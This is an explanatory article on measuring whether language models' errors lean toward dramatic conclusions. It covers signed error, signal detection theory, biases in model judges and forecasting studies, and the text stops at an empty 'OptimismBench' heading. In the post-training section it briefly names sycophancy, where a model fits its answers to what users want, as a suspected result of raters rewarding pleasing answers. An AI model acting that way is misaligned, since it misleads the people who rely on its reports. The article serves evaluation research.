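# Do language models' reasoning errors lean toward dramatic conclusions?

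## Error direction and what counts as dramatic

People now use language models to interpret medical images, security logs and research papers, and some of the answers are wrong. When the possible answers have an order, such as from harmless to dangerous or from old to new, a wrong answer falls on one side of the correct one. That side is the *error direction*. A model has a *lean* if, over many questions, its errors fall more on one side than the other.

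Two hypothetical models check the same 100 cases for danger, half of them dangerous and half harmless, and each model gets 20 wrong. The balanced model makes 10 false alarms (reporting a danger that is absent) and 10 misses (failing to report a danger that is present). The leaning model makes 18 false alarms and 2 misses. Both are 80 percent accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

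An overseer who has to act on the reports needs to tell the two models apart. The balanced model raises 50 alarms and gives 50 all-clears, and 10 of each, or 20 percent, are wrong. The leaning model raises 66 alarms, of which 18, or 27 percent, are false, and gives 34 all-clears, of which 2, or about 6 percent, are wrong. The overseer should therefore double-check the leaning model's alarms but can mostly rely on its all-clears. The leaning model is still the better choice if a miss leads to a death and a false alarm wastes an hour.

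Models with similar average errors can differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave several language models 597 drawings of a clock face, a quick bedside test for cognitive impairment, and asked for a score from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 was off by 0.67 points on average and the later GPT-5.4 by 0.75. When a score of 3 or less was counted as a sign of impairment, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19 percent of the good drawings and missed 12 percent of the poor ones, while GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 55 percent and missed 3 percent.

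Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. Either stage could make errors lean toward dramatic conclusions. The training text may be full of drama, or raters may reward answers that please them, which is one suspected source of sycophancy (fitting an answer to what the user seems to want).

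Studies that need thousands of scores usually get them from a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. However, a judge that gives the same score every time may still disagree with people.

### Three scales of drama and one of certainty

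A *dramatic conclusion* is one that is more alarming, more novel or more self-important than the evidence supports. Judging the direction of an error requires a separate scale for each of these qualities. Alarm is how bad, how close and how widespread a conclusion makes a problem seem. Novelty is how far it places something beyond what people already knew. Self-importance is how much it raises the standing of the user, the model or their work together.

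If the three were added into one drama score, a model that exaggerated every danger and called every new idea old could score zero, because its two strong leans would cancel. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applies a list of hype words by Millar and colleagues to paper abstracts, and that list already has separate categories for importance, novelty and "problem". There is also a practical reason for separate scoring. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers compare scientific findings with the news stories and tweets about them. In pilot studies, each worker rated causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism together. Agreement was very low, and the team split the job into four tasks.

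The fourth scale is expressed certainty, which is easy to mistake for drama. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, distinguish it from whether a claim is true and from whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, count overstated certainty as a form of *overclaiming*, along with overstating the scope or exclusivity of a scientific claim. They found no correlation between confident wording and factual accuracy across six models writing about 2,500 scientific concepts.

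A claim can become more dramatic while being stated with less certainty. In one of Wührl and colleagues' examples, a study reported with high certainty that fathers' conversations about weight correlate with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. In the popular version, talking to kids about their weight *could* lead to eating disorders. This claim is more frightening and applies to more people, but it is also more hedged.

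Suppose a model reads the maintenance log of a town's water pumps. A guide with five levels on each scale might run as follows.

| Level | Alarm | Novelty | Self-importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps are running normally. | The manual describes exactly this. | Any technician would notice this. | The log does not settle the matter. |
| 1 | One pump shows slight wear. | It is a small variation on a fault in the manual. | It was useful that you checked. | This might be so. |
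| 2 | One pump needs repair this month. | Two known faults have combined in an unusual way. | You noticed something the night crew overlooked. | This is probably so. |
| 3 | Part of the town will lose water this week. | No manual or report mentions this fault. | Few engineers could have spotted this. | This is almost certainly so. |
| 4 | The whole town will lose its water tonight. | This is a new kind of failure that will change how engineers design pumps. | You are the only person who can stop this. | There is no doubt about it. |

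The alarm column doesn't include "might" or "could", because hedges belong under certainty. The novelty column adapts the rubric from *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), which presents a test of novelty judgement built from 1,381 research ideas that peer reviewers had already rated. The lowest level is for ideas whose every aspect exists in prior work, the middle level is for new combinations of known approaches, and the highest is for ideas that may open new research directions.

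Suppose the log supports only the conclusion that one pump probably needs repair this month, that the manual describes the fault, and that any technician would notice it. The correct answer is then level 2 on alarm, 0 on novelty, 0 on self-importance and 2 on certainty. The model writes, "You noticed something the night crew overlooked. No manual mentions this fault, and it might cut off part of the town this week." Its signed errors, meaning the model's level minus the correct level, are +1 on alarm, +3 on novelty, +2 on self-importance and −1 on certainty. If the model had instead written that the pumps were undoubtedly running normally, its signed errors would have been −2 on alarm and +2 on certainty.

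### Hard cases

If a trial with twelve patients finds no clear difference between a drug and a placebo, a model that confidently reports that the drug has no effect has overclaimed, because twelve patients are too few to show that. But the claim isn't alarming, novel or self-important, so the error belongs only on the certainty scale. A count of "exaggerated" answers that included both this kind of error and false alarms would be a poor measure of drama.

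A gloomy answer is also correct when the evidence supports it. If the instruments show that a dam is about to fail, a model's warning and the evidence are both at level 4 on alarm, so the error is zero. A scorer who looks only at tone, or a program that counts dramatic words, will misjudge this answer. *Hype or not?* (2025), which sets out guidelines for labelling promotional adjectives in biomedical papers, gives "meticulous" as a word that may be hype in one sentence and plain description in another.

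Severity, or how much damage an error does, is also separate from how dramatic the error is. Some of the most damaging errors understate a problem. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in mental-health counselling, grades replies by how harmful they are. A reply that tells a suicidal person not to worry would rank high on any such scale, even though it understates the danger. A study that counted every severe error as dramatic would misclassify that reply.

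Advice is also hard to score, as studies of press releases written by people show. Researchers at Cardiff University counted a press release as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the journal article behind it. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019) and saw that this rule also counted added warnings as exaggeration. For example, if an article linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press release added a warning not to overdo it, the warning would count as exaggeration, though the rule was meant to catch advice like "eat more chocolate". A scale for advice therefore has to record what the advice urges as well as how direct it is.

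### Writing the scoring guide

The Cardiff studies of human writing are still the best model for a guide of this sort. For the first, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases from leading UK universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They found that 40 percent of the releases gave stronger advice than the journal article. Of the releases about correlational research, 33 percent made stronger causal claims than the article, and of those about animals, cells or simulations, 36 percent went further in applying the findings to humans.

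Those figures all depend on a neutral point. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article, but noted that articles exaggerate too, so their counts were probably too low. For a language model, the natural neutral point is the evidence it had. This has the same weakness, because a faithful summary of an exaggerated source would score zero and still mislead the reader. The guide should therefore state whether it measures distance from the source or from the truth.

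The Cardiff scale for causal claims had seven levels. The lowest two were no statement and an explicit statement of no relation. The other five, from weakest to strongest, were "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". The order is sensible, but Bratton and colleagues report later work in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated", "linked" and "might", and Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people infer a cause even from "associated with".

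Other studies have used fewer levels. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) used five categories for German medical news in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, and *Claims of causality in health news*, a 2019 trial by members of the Cardiff group, used only "strongly causal" and "cautious". Bratton and colleagues note that collapsing the middle levels lowered the exaggeration rates without changing the main results. The pump table has five levels for convenience, and might well be cut to three after a pilot with real readers.

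The test cases should cover the whole scale. A model can only err upward on a case that belongs at level 0, so a test made entirely of harmless cases will show a lean toward alarm in any model that makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a similar reason for sampling about 100 clock drawings for each of the six scores. They wanted enough cases at the extremes to see what went wrong there.

Scorers should not know where a text came from. Wührl and colleagues mixed findings from papers and the media and did not say which was which. Belem and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's rewrite sounded more certain than the original. They labelled the two texts A and B and offered five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle.

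They also ran every comparison twice, swapping the texts the second time, because some model judges' verdicts depend heavily on the order of the texts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second text. If the model's rewrite always came second, a judge like Haiku would often report a lean where none existed.

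The guide needs a rule for when two runs conflict. Belem and colleagues used a cautious one. They kept a verdict when both runs gave it, took the milder one when the runs agreed on direction but not on strength, and recorded a tie when the runs pointed opposite ways. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that turning conflicts into ties helped some judges agree with people on ordinary chatbot answers. But on a set of deliberately tricky pairs with clear right answers, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points because it threw away correct verdicts. A study of error direction should report its number of ties, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model's errors were balanced or the judge's verdicts were inconsistent.

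### Checking the judge

These precautions don't help if the judge is itself biased, and at least some judges are biased when assessing novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared each of 50 research questions reconstructed from published papers with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background reading. Two experts judged the pairs without knowing which question was which. One found the human question less obvious in 78 percent of pairs, and the other in 56 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52 percent. The experts agreed on only 60 percent of pairs, so their judgments are not a very reliable standard, but neither expert favoured GPT-5.5's questions overall.

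The effect of this lean on a study depends on the judge's job. If the judge records how much novelty an answer claims, it will record too much, and the model under test will seem to exaggerate more than it does. If the judge instead decides how novel the idea really is, it will overestimate the novelty, and a model that calls old ideas new will look accurate.

A judge can have a small average error and still be unreliable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with native speakers who had graded the same answers. Four judges were too lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 was 1.1 points too strict. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four, but its scores differed most from the human ones, by 13 points on average, with errors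 in both directions that largely cancelled. Evaluations of a judge should therefore report both the average signed difference from human scores and the average size of the difference. Correlation or percentage agreement can't replace these measures, since high agreement can hide a constant offset. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset separately for this reason.

Many model judges also avoid the ends of a scale. Zhang and colleagues' models tended to give the worst clocks a 1 instead of a 0 and the best a 4 instead of a 5, and GPT-5 still did this with 30 scored examples in the prompt. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency toward middle scores in six models that rated research ideas for novelty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model judges against 25,139 expert ratings and found that the models often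 gave near-identical, mediocre scores.

Errors toward the middle of the scale can look like a lean toward dramatic conclusions. For example, a judge might score every 0 as 1 and every 4 as 3. On a test with 80 cases at level 0 and 20 at level 4, its average error would be +0.6, which looks like a lean toward drama. With 20 cases at level 0 and 80 at level 4, the same judge's average error would be −0.6.

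Other faults are particular to one scale:

- On certainty, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that the judges of that time, GPT-4o among them, marked answers down for hedged wording regardless of whether the content was right.
- On novelty, a claim that something is new gets support whenever a search finds no close match, while a claim that it is old needs a specific earlier paper. *PRISM* (2026) found this asymmetry for human and AI reviewers alike. Novelty judges are also easy to push around: in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, altered its verdict on more than half of identical pairs.
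- On alarm, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence and unreliable on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that passes a check on one kind of danger may fail on another.

The obvious remedy, adding a second judge, helps less than one would hope. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies compare pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the users on 22 of 23 comparisons between systems, but both got the same one wrong, so neither could have corrected the other. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior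 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that panels and order swaps address differences between judges but not a bias they all share.

Belem and colleagues checked their judge against 129 people, who rated certainty in a sample of 240 text pairs on the same five-point scale. The raters agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. That is decent evidence for using this judge on this scale, but it doesn't show how the judge would do on alarm or self-importance. Because individual raters agreed so weakly, a check against one or two colleagues would have been close to worthless. Trained coders can do much better. Sumner and colleagues used a detailed protocol, spent three to four hours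 on each set of texts, and reached 91 percent agreement on the items that two people coded.

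## Measuring direction when the right answer is known

Once the test cases have correct answers and the judge has passed its checks, measuring a lean takes little more than arithmetic, but many evaluations don't do it. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions about future events. They reported accuracy, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) and calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. None of these measures shows whether the models' mistakes leaned toward "yes" or "no".

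Karkar and Chopra also describe three forecasts that went wrong after the model read recent news. The model changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" on whether a stock index would pass 6,050 and on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent. In the third forecast it changed a correct "yes" to a wrong "no", and three examples are too few to establish a lean in either direction.

### From single errors to a lean

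The basic quantity is the mean signed error over n cases:

mean signed error = sum of (model's answer − correct answer) ÷ n

The leaning model described earlier made 18 false alarms and 2 misses in 100 cases, half of them dangerous. If a false alarm counts as +1, a miss as −1 and a right answer as 0, the mean signed error is (18 − 2) ÷ 100 = +0.16. Its 95 percent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the signed errors, here 0.42. The interval runs from +0.08 to +0.24, which excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lean.

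The two error rates need separate denominators. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless cases, or 18 ÷ 50 = 36 percent. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of dangerous cases, or 2 ÷ 50 = 4 percent.

A sign test leaves out the right answers and compares the split between upward and downward errors with tosses of a fair coin. If the two directions were equally likely, 20 errors would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 2 only about once in 2,500 tries. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would turn up 26 percent of the time, so it wouldn't be evidence of a lean. The sign test ignores how large the errors are. A model that is one level too low on ten cases and four levels too high on five makes mostly downward errors, but its average error on those cases is +0.67. Both the sign test and the average error are therefore worth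 reporting.

The number of errors needed depends on how small a lean one wants to detect:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

Here p is the true share of errors that go upward. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a balanced model lopsided to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a real lean. Telling a 60/40 split from 50/50 takes 194 errors, which means auditing about 1,940 outputs if the model is wrong 10 percent of the time. A 70/30 split takes only 47 errors, but a 55/45 split takes about 780, or 7,800 outputs. More accurate models require larger audits, because errors are rarer. At a 2 percent error rate, finding 194 errors takes 9,700 outputs. The auditor also has to choose outputs at random, because people notice some errors more readily than others.

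These formulas assume that errors are independent of each other. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 model predictions about the war in Ukraine, but these concerned only 111 prediction markets, where people bet on events, and many covered the same market at overlapping times. Counting every prediction separately would have made the intervals far too narrow, so the team treated the market as the unit for its model comparisons, which left 65 units for questions about territory.

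### Noise, fixed errors and a common lean

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models forecast whether cancer trials would run to completion, and ran the forecasts six times for 150 trials. A trial's forecast typically moved by about 2 percentage points across runs, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21 percent of the trials. A single wrong answer may be this kind of noise, or the model may repeat it every time. In either case, errors show a lean only if they go the same way on many different questions.

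The signed error in a single run is L + Q + N. L is the lean, which is the same for every question. Q is the fixed error specific to one question and averages zero across questions. N is the noise in one run and averages zero across runs. The mean squared error is L² plus the variances of Q and N.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They generally sampled at least 30 answers per question and split the total error into bias² and variance. Their *error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are pure noise. In the notation above, their bias² combines L² with the variance of Q.

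They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged.

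On a multiple-choice question, "bias" here means a habit of picking one particular wrong option. Options A to D usually have no order, so this habit usually has no direction. Even on an ordered scale, a model can be biased without leaning toward higher or lower answers. If it always answers two levels too high on half the questions and two levels too low on the other half, its error is all bias, with an incoherence of 0, but the high and low errors cancel out.

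Suppose a second model is right in 90 percent of runs on every question and two levels too high in the other 10 percent. Its average error is 0.2, so its bias² is 0.04. Its variance is 0.36 and its incoherence is 0.9. By this measure its errors are mostly incoherent, but every one of them goes upward. Hägele and colleagues' results therefore neither support nor undermine the idea that models lean toward dramatic conclusions. The split between bias and variance does matter for fixing errors, because taking the most common answer from several runs would correct nearly all of the second model's errors and none of the first's.

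A lean can also be real while making up little of the total error. Khandoga and colleagues found that squared bias accounted for only 2 to 9 percent of their models' error, but they studied it because it has a consistent direction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) separates bias, information and noise to explain why training improved a model's forecasts. Rewarding the model with one scoring rule helped mainly by reducing systematic bias, while another rule helped mainly by getting more relevant information into the forecasts, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

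### Rare dangers

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a model misses 10 percent of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the harmless ones. It is twice as likely to get a dangerous case wrong as a harmless one, yet it makes 2 misses and 49 false alarms. A sign test on those 51 errors would show an overwhelming lean toward alarm, but only because 980 of the cases are harmless.

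Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, separates two things that error counts mix together. In its simplest form, every case produces some strength of evidence. Dangerous cases tend to produce more than harmless ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The observer raises an alarm when the evidence passes a *threshold*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. With H as the share of dangers detected and F as the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

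d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The value c locates the threshold, and is zero when the two error rates are equal, positive when the observer leans against raising alarms and negative when the observer leans toward raising them. The model above has H = 0.90 and F = 0.05, so d′ is 2.93 and c is +0.18, which is a slight lean against raising alarms despite its 49 false alarms.

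Moving the threshold while keeping the same sensitivity gives these results:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses among 20 dangers | False alarms among 980 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 7% | 7% | 1 | 70 |
| The model above | 10% | 5% | 2 | 49 |
| Equal error counts | 33% | 0.7% | 7 | 7 |
| Fewest errors in total | 45% | 0.3% | 9 | 3 |

This model would have to miss a third of the dangers for its errors to split evenly. Few people would accept that miss rate in a smoke detector. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which is a separate question from what the model's current threshold is.

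For the clock-drawing results, the same formulas give GPT-5 a d′ of 2.05 and a c of −0.15, based on a false-alarm rate of 19 percent and a miss rate of 12 percent. GPT-5.4's rates of 55 and 3 percent give a d′ of 1.76 and a c of −1.00. The later model was a little worse at telling good clocks from poor ones, but the main change was its much lower threshold for calling a clock poor. A clinic using GPT-5.4 might recover much of the difference by flagging only scores of 2 or less instead of 3 or less.

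### Hedged forecasts

Probability forecasts have a similar problem. The correct value is 0 if an event doesn't happen and 1 if it does, so a forecast can only be too high in the first case and too low in the second. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 30 percent of yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have a mean signed error of +0.20 on such questions, which could be mistaken for a tendency to predict big events.

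This matters for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models that are now old. The mean signed error was +0.071 for Claude Sonnet, +0.118 for GPT-4o and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro concluded that all three systematically overestimate the chance of "yes". The variance of the signed errors equals the Brier score minus the square of the mean error, so one can calculate confidence intervals from Spiro's table. Even Claude's runs from about +0.04 to +0.10, so chance doesn't explain the result.

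Hedging could explain this, however. If 30 percent of these questions resolved "yes", hedging toward 50 percent would only have had to raise the models' average forecasts from 30 percent to between about 37 and 44 percent. Spiro also notes that when a model said roughly 50 percent, the event usually happened less than half the time. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would show the same pattern on questions that mostly resolved "no".

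A second average, the *balanced* signed error, helps to separate the two explanations. It is the average of the mean signed error on questions that resolved "yes" and the mean signed error on those that resolved "no", with equal weight on each. The table compares it with the ordinary signed error for five invented forecasters, on a set of questions where 30 percent resolve "yes".

| Forecaster | Average forecast when the event happened | Average forecast when it didn't | Signed error | Balanced signed error |
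|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | +0.20 | 0 |
| Always says 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Informed and well calibrated | 65% | 15% | 0 | −0.10 |
| The same, hedged halfway to 50% | 57.5% | 32.5% | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| The same, raised by 20 points | 85% | 35% | +0.20 | +0.10 |

When fewer than half the questions resolve "yes", hedging a well-calibrated forecast toward 50 percent can make the signed error positive, but not the balanced error. A forecaster with positive values on both is leaning toward "yes". A negative balanced error is inconclusive, because the forecaster could still lean slightly toward "yes". Spiro's overall averages aren't enough to run this check. Asking each question both ways round is another option, and it works even when nobody knows the answer.

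"Yes" was the common outcome in Fezzi's main test, where 75.4 percent of the 675 cancer trials ran to completion. The average forecast of completion was 65.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 69.4 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71.4 for GPT-5.5. The signed errors therefore ranged from −0.10 to −0.04, the opposite sign from Spiro's, so current models don't simply overpredict "yes".

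Either hedging or a lean toward bad news could explain both results, because an early stop is both rarer and more alarming than completion. Hedging doesn't explain DeepSeek's answers well, since they were exactly 0 or 100 for 85 percent of the trials. Memory may also have affected the results, as the models recognised many of the trials. Of the trials that a model remembered as stopped, between 30 and 53 percent had been completed. A better test set would include rare dull events and common dramatic ones.

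### Other forecasting results from 2026

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public and measured the signed error in months. Every model's dates were too late on average, with a mean error of +9.5 months for GPT-5.4, +12.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +35.9 for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's median error was +6.5 months, so some very late guesses pulled up its mean.

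The models made breakthroughs seem further off than they were, which looks like a lean away from drama. Some of that lateness probably arises because the test contained only advances that had already happened by March 2026, though it's hard to tell how much. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks each of 100 advances could arrive at any time in the next ten years. A test limited to the ones that arrived in the first year will make the forecaster's predictions look far too late.

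Wu and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced and the other models favoured "no". The models faced the same type of question with a similar mix of correct answers, so a base rate is unlikely to explain these differences. This is decent evidence that the direction of the lean varies by model.

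Selection has the opposite effect in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. It solved 9 of the 87 that counted, so its signed error was at least +0.40, a large overestimate. However, a list of problems that a model rates as solvable will disproportionately include those whose difficulty it underestimates. The result shows that the model's picks were unreliable, but its average error over all conjectures could be much smaller.

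The best evidence here for a lean toward drama comes from Khandoga and colleagues, because they changed what the models read but kept the questions the same. Compared with the market price, three models overestimated the chance that a side would capture territory by an average of 2.0 percentage points without news articles, and 3.4 points with news and other sources in English. The increase was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, but too small to be sure of for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fixed habit of hedging can't explain why estimates changed on the same questions, and the added material did not worsen forecasts in this way on questions about diplomacy.

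Their sign test is less convincing. When the English sources moved a forecast toward capture, the move was in the wrong direction 64 to 72 percent of the time, which the team compared with 50 percent. But only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", and prices in markets like these mostly drift down, so most upward moves would turn out wrong whatever caused them. A fairer comparison is with how often the price rose at all.

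### Errors that models have in common

Spiro's main finding is that the three models' signed errors were highly correlated. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and warns that consulting several of them adds little.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though the warning may be right. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which alone produces a high correlation. If 30 percent of questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who answered with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of about 0.72. Computing the correlation separately for "yes" and "no" questions would remove this effect.

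Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, studied newer models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. They compared each model with a baseline that gives every question the same base-rate probability. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models did only modestly better than the baseline, with Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 against about 0.216 (lower is better). The correlation between the Claude models' squared errors was 0.53 on older events and 0.75 on the newer ones, which the researchers attribute to shared hedging around the base rate. They don't report signed errors, so their results can't show which direction the errors lean.

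In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily opinions on large US-listed stocks, and they leaned clearly toward Buy. When all three gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock in a calm market, the calls were unanimous Buys 97 percent of the time. After a market fall, the figure was still 95.6 percent. Zhang estimates the number of independent opinions the three models provide as 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.96, the three models provide about 1.03 independent opinions.

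Nearly all of the shared mistakes must have been Buy recommendations on stocks that then did not rise, so the errors leaned toward optimism rather than alarm. The size of the lean is uncertain because Zhang left out the days when a model's answer was Hold, the natural choice for a cautious adviser.

When models share an error, changing the model or rewriting the prompt may do little to reduce it. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 percent of the variation in error. Their main analysis squares the errors, so it shows that models share mistakes but not whether they rate teachers too kindly or too harshly.

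### Errors of sign and size

Researchers often have a model label thousands of texts and then test whether two groups of texts differ. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 18 models, the best of which are now old. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels, which they treated as correct, and again with each model's labels. This can produce four kinds of error:

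- A **Type I** error is a false alarm: the model's labels show a statistically significant difference and the human labels don't.
- A **Type II** error is a miss: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
- A **Type S** error is one of sign: both sets of labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- A **Type M** error is one of magnitude: both show a difference in the same direction, but of a different size.

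GPT-4o, the best model overall, raised false alarms on 26 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a difference, it missed 32 percent and got the direction wrong for another 4 percent. When it got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by an average of 41 percent. All 18 models missed differences more often than they raised false alarms. If finding a difference is the more dramatic result, this is evidence against a lean toward dramatic conclusions.

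Random labelling mistakes could also explain the misses, because they blur real differences between groups. When Baumann and colleagues assigned labels completely at random, the tests missed 93 percent of real differences and raised false alarms in only 8 percent of the comparisons where there was no difference. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was three times as high. Random mistakes don't easily account for that higher rate, which suggests that the model mislabelled some groups of texts more often than others.

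Type S and Type M errors can make a conclusion either more or less dramatic. Reporting that a drug raises stroke risk when it actually lowers it is alarming, while the reverse mistake is reassuring. Baumann and colleagues' abstract describes Type M errors as exaggerated effects, but their formula drops the sign of the error. If the true difference is 10 points, models that report 14 and 6 both score 0.4. A study of error direction should record these scores as +0.4 and −0.4.

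Anyone who measures a lean with a model judge faces the same risks. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses that had none, and reversed 68 percent of the real differences. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the judge and its prompt before looking at any results, and by having people label a random sample. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-alarm rate was around 10 percent, but a sample that small will miss many real differences.

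## Measuring direction when no right answer is available

Many questions have no known right answer. Nobody knows yet whether a particular shop's online store will make a profit, and the true probability for a one-off case cannot be looked up. But a model's answers to related questions should be consistent with each other. If a model puts the chance of a profit at 70 percent and, in a separate conversation, the chance of no profit at 45 percent, the two add up to 115 percent, so at least one is too high.

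Inconsistency of this kind is associated with error. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short sets of records, such as how often a news source had been right before. Each model estimated the chance of an event directly and then, in separate requests, estimated the quantities needed to calculate that chance. In every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated figures went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap didn't show which figure was more accurate, though. When it was large, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

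An inconsistency can also have a direction. The hard part is working out what the direction means.

### OptimismBench

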